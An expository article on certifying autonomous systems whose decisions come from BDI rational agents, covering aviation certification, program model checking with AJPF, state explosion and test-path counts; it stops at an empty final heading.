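# Combining formal verification, testing and simulation to certify autonomous systems built on rational agents

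## Rational agents and the evidence certification asks for

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides for itself what to do and when. Driverless cars, unmanned aircraft, satellites and household robots all have some autonomy, but the amount varies widely. If such a system could hurt people, its makers usually have to persuade a public authority that it is safe enough before it goes into service. Researchers have developed a way to do this for systems whose high-level decisions are made by a rational agent, which is a program that chooses actions for explicit reasons, held as beliefs, goals and plans. The method combines mathematical proof about the agent with tests and simulations of what surrounds it.

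### What makes an agent rational

An engineer checking a payroll program asks what it does and when. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that a program that chooses its own actions also raises the question of why it chose them. Neural networks, genetic algorithms and large control systems can all act without human help, so they are agents in a loose sense, but their reasons are often opaque even to the people who built them. Fisher and colleagues therefore reserve the term "rational agent" for a program that has explicit reasons for its choices and can produce them on request.

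A conventional controller contains no such reasons. *Certification of a Civil UAS*, by Cameron, Webster and colleagues, describes a heading controller for a simulated light aircraft. (A UAS, or unmanned aircraft system, is the aircraft together with its ground station and radio links.) The controller subtracts the present heading from the commanded one, caps the difference so that the aircraft does not bank too steeply, and passes the result to the ailerons. When commanded to turn 90 degrees, it turns the aircraft smoothly at a little under three degrees per second. It would turn the aircraft just as smoothly towards a mountain, because the reasons for choosing a heading lie outside the controller.

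A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that has been trained to turn sensor readings into actions. Its choices depend on a great many numerical parameters, so an inspector cannot point to a line of code that accounts for them. Dennis's later paper *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, which shares its title with the joint article, contrasts this direct statistical link between inputs and outputs with a modular design whose decision-making part can be formally verified. That design still uses learning, in image classifiers and statistical mapping that supply information to the agent, but the agent makes the decisions.

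An agent that follows readable rules is not necessarily a rational agent. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, first modelled a reactive agent with rules such as "if an aircraft is approaching head-on, turn right". They then wrote a rational agent that also considers what it believes the other aircraft is about to do. This lets a programmer tell the agent to turn right unless the turn itself looks dangerous, an exception that human pilots apply without thinking and call airmanship.

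The usual design for rational agents is BDI, short for belief-desire-intention. Each term names a data structure. A belief is a stored statement about the world, which may be incomplete or false. A desire is a long-term goal. An intention is a goal the agent is actively pursuing, stored with its remaining steps. The programmer supplies the plans. In Gwendolen, a BDI language designed so that its programs can be verified, a plan has a triggering event, a guard (a condition that must also hold) and a list of "deeds" to carry out. The aircraft agent that Webster and colleagues wrote had 44 plans.

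### One turn of the reasoning cycle

An agent senses, deliberates and acts in a loop called its reasoning cycle. The following three plans, for an agent that controls a small indoor robot, show how the cycle works. Plans higher in the list take priority.

```
Plan 1   when  obstacle is a belief
         do    stop

Plan 2   when  battery_low is a belief
         if    recharge is not yet a goal
         do    add the goal recharge

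Plan 3   when  recharge is a goal
         if    path is a belief
         do    follow_path
```

Suppose the robot is moving towards its charger when a box falls into the corridor. Before the box falls, the robot's beliefs are battery_low and path, its goal is recharge, and its intention is to follow the path.

The next turn begins with sensing. A laser scanner measures 1.4 metres to the nearest surface ahead. Perception code compares that figure with a threshold of two metres and passes the agent only the fact obstacle, not the distance. The agent adds obstacle to its beliefs and then deliberates. Plan 2 does not apply, because recharge is already a goal. The conditions of Plans 1 and 3 both hold, but Plan 1 ranks higher, so the agent acts by sending the command "stop" to the motor controller, which works out how hard to brake. The agent still has the goal of recharging. When somebody removes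 the box, the perception code withdraws obstacle, and a later turn selects Plan 3 again. A Gwendolen agent also processes messages and chooses among several intentions in each turn, but the order of events is much the same.

If the programmer had put Plan 3 at the top, a tester who tried the obstacle, the path and the low battery separately would see correct behaviour every time. The robot would drive into the box only when obstacle and path were both beliefs and recharge was a goal. Dennis makes the same point with an even smaller agent, which has two plans, and reports that wrong priorities among simultaneous events are typical of the errors that verification uncovers. The robot's program has only eight combinations of beliefs, or sixteen counting whether recharge is a goal, so a computer can try them all.

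### The pilot's work and the autopilot's

The robot's agent ordered the stop and the motor controller did the braking. Engineers call a design that divides the work this way a hybrid agent architecture. *Verifiable Autonomy* (Fisher, 2015) explains it using the example of a cockpit. An autopilot can hold a course, keep the aircraft steady in rough air and steer around obstacles. The human pilot decides where to go, when to change the route and what to do in an emergency. An unmanned aircraft with a hybrid architecture keeps the autopilot, and a rational agent makes the decisions the pilot would have made.

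Cameron and colleagues built their simulated aircraft along these lines and added a third part. Their agent, the Executive, sends a destination to a Planner, which searches a map of navigation points for the shortest route and returns a list of waypoints. The Executive either rejects the route or passes it to the flight control system, which works out the headings. They kept the search out of the Executive because heavy computation there would have slowed its reactions. In their example, one of two routes is quicker but may bring the aircraft too close to another aircraft. An Executive that believes separation is critical for safety and time is not picks the slower route, and anyone who inspects its beliefs can see why.

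The division also makes proof practical. Speed, lift and wind vary continuously, and no computer can list all their values. The agent works with a limited set of yes-or-no facts, because other components have already compared the measurements with thresholds. But the agent depends entirely on those components. If the scanner misses the box, the robot's agent will reason correctly from a false belief and keep driving.

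### Certification and the impasse of about 2011

Certification is a regulator's decision, based on submitted evidence, that a system meets the rules for its intended use. In aviation, the manufacturer submits a prototype and shows that it conforms to the airworthiness code for its class, and the regulator then awards a type certificate. Part of the evidence concerns failure rates. *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) gives the limits for manned aircraft, which are stricter for failures with worse consequences. A minor failure must have a probability below one in a thousand per flight hour, a major one below one in 100,000, a hazardous one below one in ten million, and a catastrophic one below one in a billion. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so no test programme could directly observe a rate that low.

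Cameron and colleagues classify a failure of the collision-avoidance function as catastrophic, but they cite a NASA report that would classify it only as major, because air traffic controllers also keep aircraft apart in the most tightly controlled airspace. The requirements for the two classifications differ by a factor of ten thousand.

None of this covers the pilot. A manufacturer of manned aircraft may assume a qualified crew, whose competence is covered by licensing. Without a crew, the aircraft's software must make decisions that were never certified as part of an aircraft. Patchett and colleagues also note that the standard failure analysis, which checks whether a function runs when it should not, fails to run when it should, or runs incorrectly, reveals little about the quality of those decisions.

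Around 2010 there were no rules for such software. "The regulators want to see examples to see if it's safe or not," Lambert Dopping-Hepenstal of BAE Systems said in AINonline's *Group seeks approval for civil UAVs* (2009), but industry wanted the regulations before it committed itself to development. He called this a Catch-22. The Ministry of Defence, a prospective user, described a similar "chicken and egg situation" in *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). It concerned sense-and-avoid equipment, which does the job of a pilot looking out of the window. No approved system existed, and nobody had formally agreed what one should contain. Patchett and colleagues still described an impasse in 2015.

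Britain tried to solve this problem through ASTRAEA, a research programme that seven companies and the government funded jointly. In *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, its programme director, Dopping-Hepenstal, describes a "virtual certification" exercise. The team took a small airliner that was already certified, the Jetstream 31, and converted it on paper into an unmanned aircraft. They amended its certification documents wherever a new or modified system required it and sent them to the British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), for review and comment. The CAA could therefore examine a specific design before anyone had built it, but its comments fell far short of certification. In April 2013 an adapted Jetstream flew 500 miles from Lancashire to Inverness, but a pilot on the ground commanded it, so the flight offered little evidence about software that replaces the pilot's judgement.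 *BAE Systems*, a later account from the Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI), concludes that attitudes and regulation had proved greater hurdles than technology.

The CAA was not silent in the meantime. It had published guidance, CAP 722, since 2002, and the revision history in the CAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2015) dates the fourth edition to 6 April 2010. Cameron and colleagues summarise what that edition asked of an unmanned aircraft that was to mix routinely with other traffic:

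- Safety: it must be no less safe than a manned aircraft.
- Equivalence: it must be able to comply with the existing rules of aviation.
- Transparency: it must fit in with existing air traffic control and need no special services, and its presence must not adversely affect other users of the airspace.

Until an aircraft could meet these requirements, it flew either in airspace closed to everyone else or below 400 feet and within sight of its operator. The guidance has been revised many times since, and the CAA's *CAP 722* (2024) is version 9.2.

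Equivalence gave advocates of formal proof an opportunity. Safety in the first sense is measured in rates, which require statistics, but the existing rules are written down, and a programmer can translate at least some of them into logic. Fisher concedes that nobody can prove an agent behaves just as a pilot would. Webster and colleagues instead ask the narrower question of whether the agent's choices conform to the Rules of the Air, which every pilot must obey. They consider a positive answer one piece of evidence for certification, not a sufficient case. Even that evidence is hard to complete, because the Rules run to around 15,000 words and some of them depend on notions that are hard to define exactly, such as likelihood or another pilot's intention.

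### Proof, testing and simulation

Formal verification is mathematical proof, often automated, that a program or model satisfies a precisely stated property. Its most common form is model checking, in which a computer explores every possible execution and reports any that breaks the property. For agents, the tool is usually AJPF, which checks the agent program itself. Patchett and colleagues distinguish verification of any kind, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system does what is needed. An agent can meet its specification and still fly badly if the specification doesn't capture what good flying requires.

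Testing means running a program or machine on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Simulation puts the system, or a model of it, into a computed environment, where engineers can stage collisions safely and repeat a scenario thousands of times with random variations (Monte Carlo simulation). How useful the results are depends on fidelity, which is how closely the simulation matches the system and surroundings it represents. Patchett and colleagues write that an aircraft model may be anything from a moving point to a full physical model, with control surfaces that reach their limits and computers that respond late. Sensor models vary just as widely. In an early version of the Liverpool simulation, the collision-avoidance function received the exact position and heading of every other aircraft. Real sensors deliver intermittent readings with errors, and Cameron and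 colleagues expected such errors to change the outcomes. The difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour after deployment is called the reality gap.

Each kind of evidence is incomplete. A proof about an agent covers its decisions but not their results, and holds only for the specified properties and the inputs allowed for. It applies to the aircraft only if the onboard software corresponds to what the model checker examined, which Webster and colleagues had to assume. Testing uses the real system but covers only a sample of its behaviour, and gives no guarantee about untested cases. Simulation can cover far more cases, but Cameron and colleagues warn that even billions of runs are not exhaustive and could miss a critical failure. Every run is also subject to the model's inaccuracies. Patchett and colleagues, who favour virtual methods, think it unlikely that any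 unmanned aircraft will ever be certified on virtual evidence alone. They value simulation more for showing the flight-test team which conditions are difficult.

The methods have gaps in different places, which is the main argument for combining them. Fisher and colleagues assign formal verification to the agent's decisions, mathematical analysis and simulated testing to the continuous controllers, and tests in real surroundings to sensors, engines and other hardware. This division by layer is sensible, but it doesn't cover the interfaces between layers. For example, the robot that misses the box may have a correct agent and a correct brake but a fault in the code that turns distances into beliefs.

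The combined approach came mainly from the University of Liverpool, where the computer scientists Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster worked with the flight-simulation engineers Mike Jump and Neil Cameron. Webster, Cameron and colleagues combined model checking and simulation for unmanned aircraft in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*. The same group's *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* followed in 2014 and included 23 example properties. Fisher's list of collaborators from 2015 also includes Sandor Veres and Owen McAree, engineers at Sheffield, and Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Dennis later continued the work at Manchester.

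## Proving properties of the agent program

Most model checkers explore a description of the program that an engineer writes in the tool's own input language, so a mistake in the description can hide a mistake in the program. Program model checking instead runs the actual program through every branch it can reach under a given environment model, which describes the inputs the agent may receive. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) does this for Gwendolen agents before they go into operation, so it does not slow them down, an advantage that *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) emphasises.

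### How the search works

An ordinary run follows one path through a program. A model checker also starts along one path, but whenever the program reaches a choice, such as which reading a sensor delivers, the checker saves the program's complete state, follows one option and returns later for the others. It also stores every state it visits. If a path leads to a stored state, the checker abandons that path because it has already explored what follows or will do so later. An agent may run indefinitely, so without this step the search might never end.

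To check a property, AJPF negates it and converts the result into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, which accepts exactly those runs that break the property. Because runs can be infinite, AJPF uses a Büchi automaton. The automaton is much smaller than the program, and the tool advances the two together, storing pairs of program and automaton states. If the automaton accepts a run, that run is a counterexample, a list of inputs and choices under which the program breaks the property. If the tool explores every branch without finding a counterexample, it has proved the property for that program and that environment model.

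The indoor robot's program is small enough to check by hand. Its three plans, in order of priority, stop the robot for an obstacle, add the goal `recharge` when the battery is low, and follow the path if `recharge` is a goal and `path` is a belief. The check assumes that the agent starts with no beliefs or goals and carries out at most one plan per turn, and that the motor controller obeys the last command until it receives another.

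The robot's three yes-or-no inputs give 2^3 = 8 possible readings at each turn, so ten turns have 8^10 possible histories, more than a billion. The state at the end of a turn consists only of the three beliefs, whether recharge is a goal, and whether the last command was stop, follow_path or nothing yet. That makes 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 combinations, of which only 22 can occur. A model checker covers every history of any length by trying all eight readings from each of these 22 states, which takes 176 turns.

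Suppose the robot must never go on following a path it no longer believes in. At the end of every turn, then, if the last command was follow_path, path must be a belief. The automaton for the negated property waits for a turn that ends with follow_path as the last command and no belief in a path. The search finds one three turns from the start:

| Turn | Inputs that are true | Plan selected | Last command |
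|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | battery_low, path | Plan 2 | none yet |
| 2 | battery_low, path | Plan 3 | follow_path |
| 3 | battery_low | none | follow_path |

By the third turn the path has disappeared, perhaps because somebody has closed a door. There is no obstacle, recharge is already a goal, and Plan 3 needs a path. No plan applies, so the agent sends nothing and the motor controller keeps executing its last command. The three plans are correct, but the program lacks one for this case. The programmer could add a Plan 4 at the bottom of the list that sends "stop" when recharge is a goal and path is not a belief. A fresh search then finds 19 reachable states, none of which breaks the property.

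### A language for beliefs and goals

A model checker needs the property in a formal language. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, defined such a language for AJPF, and Webster and colleagues later used it for their 23 aircraft properties. It extends temporal logic, which describes how the truth of a statement changes during a run, with operators that refer to the agent's internal state.

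| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| □p, "always p" | p is true now and in every later state |
| ◇p, "eventually p" | p is true now or in some later state |
| p U q, "p until q" | q is true in some state, and p is true in every state before it |
| B(a, f) | agent a believes f |
| G(a, f) | agent a has the goal f |
| I(a, f) | agent a has the goal f and has selected a plan to achieve it |
| A(a, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, and a took it |
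| P(f) | f is a percept that holds in the environment |

"Eventually p" is shorthand for "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" never becomes true. With only one agent, the agent's name can be left out, so the robot's property is written □(A follow_path → B path). The operators for beliefs and goals are simple lookups in the agent's data. The language cannot express one agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs.

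A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a finite path is enough to refute it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite path can refute this, because the good thing might still happen later. But if the program has finitely many states, a run in which it never happens must at some point enter a loop, so the model checker looks for such loops.

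Someone must turn each requirement into a formula before AJPF can check it. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) started from the rule that a nuclear inspection robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within five centimetres. They wrote the rule in the structured English of FRET, a requirements tool that translated it into temporal logic automatically. As with the indoor robot, code outside the Gwendolen agent compares the distance with a threshold. The agent receives only the fact "too close", and AJPF's proof starts from that fact. Benjumea and colleagues used a second verifier, Dafny, for the software that connects the agent to the robot. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), every component of the robot has a contract, and the guarantees in the agent's contract become the formulas for AJPF.

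### The layers of AJPF

The bottom layer of AJPF is Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker for Java programs. JPF is a virtual machine that executes compiled Java and, unlike most virtual machines, can return to an earlier point in a run and take another branch. The middle layer, the Agent Infrastructure Layer, is a library of Java classes for beliefs, goals, intentions, plans and the steps of a reasoning cycle. The top layer is an interpreter, built from those classes, for a particular agent language such as Gwendolen. When AJPF checks a Gwendolen agent, JPF executes the interpreter, which executes the agent.

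On its own, JPF would branch and compare states in the middle of Java operations that make no difference to the agent. AJPF therefore has a controller that runs an agent through one complete reasoning cycle before checking the property and advancing the automaton. With several agents, a scheduler selects which one runs next, and *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains that the model checker also branches over this choice.

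With the shared middle layer, Dennis and colleagues did not need to write a new model checker for each language. They wrote an interpreter for SAAPL in about a week and one for GOAL in about two. They then verified a system in which a SAAPL agent, a GOAL agent and a Gwendolen agent worked together. They did not prove that their GOAL interpreter behaves as the language's published definition requires, although they thought such a proof feasible.

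Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues (2024), in *CAN-VERIFY*, raise a related objection to Gwendolen. Its interpreter always takes the first applicable plan, whereas the formal definitions of BDI languages usually allow any applicable plan. A proof that relies on Gwendolen's rule may therefore fail for an interpreter that can choose any applicable plan. For an agent that will run in Gwendolen, however, Gwendolen's rule is the right one to check. The indoor robot depends on this rule, because it might drive into the box if the agent could pick either Plan 1 or Plan 3 when both apply.

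### Readings that could never occur

The eight readings in the robot example came from an environment model that allows everything. A more obvious choice is to model one particular situation. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) describes a Gwendolen taxi on a small grid with one ride to complete and obstacles on three sides. AJPF checked that if the taxi could not avoid a collision, it chose the obstacle that would damage it least. The check visited 25,465 states and searched up to 444 steps deep. The model let the expected damage vary but fixed the positions, so the proof does not cover a taxi that starts one square away.

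Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, left the environment unrestricted instead. They listed the inputs an agent could receive and had the model checker try every combination. For their satellites, they took the list from the code of the "abstraction engine", which turns measurements into beliefs, such as that a thruster is broken or that the satellite is close to its position. During the check, a short Java program replaced the rest of the satellite and delivered a random selection of these beliefs. At each random choice, AJPF branched and explored every outcome.

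A property that holds for every possible sequence of inputs also holds for those that occur in the real world, so nobody needs to know which ones do. A counterexample, however, may be a false alarm because it may depend on inputs that could never occur. In a study of cruise control, Dennis and colleagues found that they were checking cases in which the driver braked and accelerated at the same time. They hesitated to exclude these cases because a faulty sensor might report them.

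A stated assumption can remove a false alarm. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that whenever the indoor robot has the goal of recharging, it eventually follows a path. AJPF would reject this property and report a loop in which no path ever appears. If the building always has a route to the charger, the engineer can add the assumption that a path appears again and again. But the check would still fail, because the unrestricted environment can supply an obstacle every time it supplies a path, and Plan 1 takes priority. The assumption must be that there is, again and again, a turn with a path and no obstacle:

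```
□◇(B path ∧ ¬B obstacle)  →  □(G recharge → ◇A follow_path)
```

This formula holds, and it makes the assumption explicit, so a regulator can question it and a monitor on the running robot can check it. If the engineer had simulated a corridor with a permanent route, the assumption would have been hidden in the simulation's code. Dennis and colleagues give this as one of their main reasons for preferring unrestricted inputs.

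However, their environment models do have some restrictions. To limit the search, they let the satellite's inputs change only when the agent acts, using the simplifying assumption that reasoning takes no time. They also compiled the lists of inputs by hand, so they may have missed some, and their checks of several satellites exclude corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents.

### Beliefs in place of facts

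Ideally an engineer would prove □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, but for a robot in a real building this would require a model of the building, the motors and the people in it. Dennis and colleagues instead prove properties of the agent's beliefs. They write □B¬bad, which means that the agent always believes the bad thing is not happening. Their description in words, that the agent never believes something bad happens, is weaker, because an agent may have no belief either way. AJPF accepts only simple statements after B, so □B¬bad cannot be entered as it stands. The safety properties in their cruise-control study have a more practical form, such as □(A accelerate → B safe), which means that the car accelerates only if it believes that doing so is safe.

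The proof therefore concerns what the agent tries to do, given its information. Their simplest study shows how much this can differ from what happens. A robot searches a three-by-three grid for a survivor in the rubble of a collapsed building, and its sensors may or may not report a human at each step. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been in every square. The formula lists all nine squares because the property language cannot express "every". But the agent adds the belief that it is in a square when it orders the move, so the property would hold even if the wheels spun without moving the robot.

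Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions to prove that the robot actually finds the survivor: the robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square, it believes it has reached a square exactly when it has, and the human does not move. A theorem prover then derived the conclusion automatically. If the human could move, the derivation would fail, because the robot and survivor could keep missing each other.

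The cruise-control study takes its facts about the world from an existing proof. Loos and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for continuous motion, to show that cars do not collide if their controllers keep a certain safe distance, which depends on speed, braking power and reaction time. The agent that Dennis and colleagues wrote also tries to reach the speed limit, and a second version overtakes according to the UK Highway Code. They proved that the agent still accelerates or changes lane only when it believes this is safe. The extra aims therefore do not break the rule that the collision proof relies on, as long as the car correctly calculates what is safe.

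### Satellites and state explosion

The satellite agents were a harder test, because their programmers had not written them with verification in mind. Each satellite had to take up a position in a formation and, if a fuel line burst, switch to the spare. The team first tried the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures, and on a physical test rig, where people pushed the satellites off course. Model checking then showed that the agents lacked plans for some situations. For example, a report of a broken thruster could arrive after the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre, or a thruster could be reported broken again just after a successful repair. The programmers added plans for these cases. This is the study's best evidence that the method is worthwhile, because both simulation and physical tests had missed the gaps.

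Dennis and colleagues ran the checks on a dual-core laptop. The properties differ from row to row:

| What AJPF checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no failures | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster can fail | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, three thrusters can fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Leader, four satellites moving into a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader, satellites changing formation | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

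AJPF explored only about one to seven states a second, because generating each new state requires running an interpreter inside a slow virtual machine. Some states also take much longer to generate than others. The leader's 1,381 states took more than twice as long as a single satellite's 2,890, and Dennis and colleagues attribute such differences to how much logical reasoning the agent does between states.

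A faster machine would speed up verification but wouldn't help much with the number of states. Each extra yes-or-no input doubles the number of possible readings, and each extra agent can multiply the number of states, a problem known as state explosion. When Dennis and colleagues added bidders to simulated auctions in 2011, the number of states rose exponentially, and they kept to a handful of agents.

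Assumptions add to the problem by making the property's automaton larger. The satellite study includes a proof that a satellite reaches its position even if thruster x breaks, assuming the satellite can always repair x. When the team tried to add the same conditions for thrusters y and z, the automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time. The published proof therefore covers a satellite on which only x can break.

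AJPF avoids exploring unnecessary states in several ways. Its developers marked stretches of Java code as atomic, so that JPF does not branch inside them. They also excluded counters and other bookkeeping from the comparison of states, because the tool would otherwise explore both of two states that differ only in a counter. AJPF also saves work by checking the property once per reasoning cycle instead of after every step. Another technique, slicing, removes the parts of a program that cannot affect the property. As of 2011, the group had adapted slicing for agents but had not yet built it into AJPF's shared layer.

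Another remedy is to check agents one at a time. In the rescue study, a second robot lifts the rubble. Dennis and colleagues proved separately that the searcher sends a message if it finds a human, and that the lifter eventually believes the human is free if it receives such a message. If we assume that messages arrive, these two results imply that whenever the searcher finds a human, the lifter eventually believes the human is free, so AJPF never has to explore the two robots together.

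### Faster tools and other agent languages

Program model checking avoids translation but is much slower. An earlier project had translated agents from the language AgentSpeak into the input language of Spin, a mature model checker. Its test case was a pair of robots on Mars, one to find rubbish and one to burn it. Spin checked a property of this system in 65 seconds and visited 333,413 states. Dennis and colleagues rewrote the agents in Gwendolen, and AJPF took nine hours to check the same property, about 500 times as long, although it visited only 23,655 states.

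One compromise is to have AJPF generate the graph of states and pass it to a faster tool. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) describes how Dennis, Fisher and Webster linked AJPF to Spin and PRISM in this way. PRISM was clearly the more efficient, but the largest example had only 408 states. PRISM also handles probabilities, which would be useful for agents. If a sensor is right 98 per cent of the time, for example, an engineer would like to know how often the agent acts safely, and AJPF alone cannot calculate that.

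Xu and colleagues developed CAN-verify for programmers with no training in logic. The tool accepts agents written in CAN, a BDI language, and automatically checks properties such as whether a task always succeeds. Users can add simple properties in fixed English phrases. CAN-verify translates the agent into bigraphs, a mathematical notation in which a program runs by rewriting a graph, then generates all possible executions and passes them to PRISM.

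In one example, a drone simultaneously collects dust samples and takes photographs after a volcanic eruption. A syntax check found no errors, but the model checker found that the mission sometimes fails. This can happen when the dust task takes the working memory and the photo task takes the storage. Each task then needs what the other holds, so neither can finish. When Xu and colleagues made the drone do one task after the other, every execution succeeded.

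They also tried a robot that cleans and inspects a building. As they added floors, the time needed to generate its states rose exponentially, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours. They consider this acceptable for a tool that programmers use at the design stage. The tool's results also apply to that stage, because CAN-verify can record the effects of an action but cannot make a machine carry it out. In both examples, the environment is represented only by the agent's initial beliefs, so unlike the satellites, the agents never receive unexpected readings halfway through a task.

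Yang and Holvoet work with vGOAL, a variant of GOAL meant for safe decision-making. Their tool generates the states with the same code that runs the agents, then passes them to the model checkers NuSMV and Storm. In the 2024 case study, three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station. They compete for the same locations, and any of their actions may fail. With one delivery per robot there were 1,799 states, and the check with NuSMV took 92 seconds. With three deliveries each there were 45,743 states, and the check took 7 hours 21 minutes. NuSMV ran for only 24 minutes of that time, and the tool spent the rest generating states.

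Yang and Holvoet's method, which they call efficient, is not obviously faster than AJPF. One of their scenarios had 16,139 states and took 57 minutes on a 2020 laptop, while AJPF's satellite check had 16,609 states and took 79 minutes on an older machine. States in the two systems are not equivalent, so this comparison is rough, and Yang and Holvoet leave a direct one to future work. Their method has a clearer advantage when there are many properties to check, because it generates the states once, while AJPF repeats its search for each property.

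*Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL* (2025) makes the generation itself faster. The earlier version repeated work whenever a robot moved on to its next delivery, so its running time grew with the number of goals multiplied by the number of states. The new version stores the results, so its running time grows with the number of states alone. In 30 scenarios with up to three robots, the number of states also stopped growing once the robots had enough goals. The paper does not explain why, but if this is true in general, a long list of deliveries need not be harder to verify than a moderate one.

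Their 2024 paper also offers a shortcut for large systems. The tool checks each robot on its own, then checks the three together in every combination in which each has a single delivery. For the largest scenario, these eleven small checks took 25 minutes in total. Any error they find is a real error in the program. If they find none, the full scenario may still contain one, and only the seven-hour search can rule that out.

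## Choosing tests for agent programs

A model checker can treat two histories as one if they leave the program in the same state. A tester usually sees what a program does but not its complete state, so two histories that look alike may lead to different behaviour later. The number of tests an agent program needs therefore depends on how many histories it can have.

BDI programs can have a great many possible execution paths, largely because of how they recover from failure. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, give the example of an agent that wants to go home and has one plan each for catching a train, cycling and taking a bus. It walks to the station, but the trains are late, so the first plan fails. Rain rules out cycling, so the agent tries the bus and finds that the drivers are on strike. If the rain has stopped by then, it may cycle. Many BDI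 languages automatically try another plan in this way, but some, such as Jason, let the programmer decide what happens after a failure.

The order of events matters. The cycling plan might work if the agent chose it first, but not if the agent had already walked to the station and left the bicycle at home. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore judge a set of tests by a strict criterion called "all paths", which requires at least one test for every route the program can take from start to finish, including every point where an action can fail.

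### Counting the paths

Winikoff and Cranefield count the routes by treating the program as a tree, in which each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it and each plan branches into its subgoals. They assume a regular tree with d layers of goals. Every goal has j applicable plans, which the agent may try in any order. The plans at the bottom have ℓ actions and no subgoals. Every other plan has k subgoals, with ℓ actions before the first, ℓ between each one and the next, and ℓ after the last. In the formulas below, S is the number of ways a goal g or plan p at a given level can succeed, and F is the number of ways it can fail.

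```
Bottom plan
    S(p[0]) = 1
    F(p[0]) = ℓ

Plan with subgoals
    S(p[d]) = S(g[d])^k
    F(p[d]) = ℓ + (F(g[d]) + ℓ·S(g[d])) · (1 + S(g[d]) + … + S(g[d])^(k-1))

Goal, without failure handling
    S(g[d]) = j · S(p[d-1])
    F(g[d]) = j · F(p[d-1])

Goal, with failure handling
    S(g[d]) = sum over i = 1…j of  j!/(j-i)! · F(p[d-1])^(i-1) · S(p[d-1])
    F(g[d]) = j! · F(p[d-1])^j
```

A plan succeeds only if all its subgoals do, so its number of successful runs is the product of theirs. With failure handling, the i-th term of the sum counts the runs in which i − 1 plans fail before one succeeds. The goal fails only if all j plans fail, which can happen in j! orders.

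A delivery robot might know two routes to an office. Each route's plan has two subgoals, getting through a door and handing over a parcel, and the robot has two plans for each subgoal. Each of these smaller plans is a single action. A route's plan also has one action before its subgoals, one between them and one after. So j, k and d are 2 and ℓ is 1, and the program has 5 goals, 10 plans and 14 actions.

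| | Succeeds, no failure handling | Fails, no failure handling | Succeeds, with failure handling | Fails, with failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One way of opening the door | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Getting through the door | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| One route | 4 | 13 | 16 | 31 |
| The whole delivery | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |

With failure handling, the robot can get through the door in four ways: either method works on the first try, or either works after the other fails. A route can fail at its first action (1 way), at the door (2), at the middle action (4), at the handover (4 × 2 = 8) or at the last action (4 × 4 = 16), which makes 31 ways. The delivery succeeds if the first route works (2 × 16 = 32) or if it fails and the other works (2 × 31 × 16 = 992). Including failed deliveries, failure handling raises the total from 34 paths to 2,946. A fixed order of plans, such as Gwendolen's, would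 reduce this to 144 if every plan were always applicable. Winikoff and Cranefield count every order because different plans may be applicable at different times.

Slightly larger trees have far more paths. The last column of the next table gives the number of tests under a weaker criterion, "all edges".

| Plans per goal | Subgoals per plan | Layers of goals | Actions | All paths, no failure handling | All paths, with failure handling | All edges |
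|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 62 | 742 | 2.5 × 10^13 | 141 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 363 | 7.9 million | 3.6 × 10^107 | 6,391 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 776 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 9 × 10^157 | 1,585 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 627 | 5.2 × 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^185 | 10,777 |

Covering all paths of the smallest tree would take nearly 800,000 years at one test per second. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about seven billion paths, and usually far fewer.

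Ignoring paths with implausibly many failures can still leave too many to test. In the delivery example, only 426 of the 2,946 paths have two failed actions or fewer. But in the tree with three plans, three subgoals and three layers, about 9 × 10^47 paths have at most one failed action in ten.

Removing failure handling would make the agent much less reliable. In the same tree, if each action independently fails 5 per cent of the time, the agent misses its main goal in 72 per cent of runs without failure handling and in 0.81 per cent with it. But failure handling also makes the agent hard to test, because most of its paths end in failure but a randomly chosen run will seldom follow one.

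Real programs are less regular than these trees. Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed the published design of a workflow program at Daimler, which had 57 goals. Assuming one action in each plan, they counted 1.1 million paths without failure handling and 1.6 trillion with it. They concluded that testing a whole BDI system is not feasible and that developers should also use evidence from other sources, including formal methods. In 2014, however, they thought model checkers could handle only quite small agent systems.

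### Covering every edge

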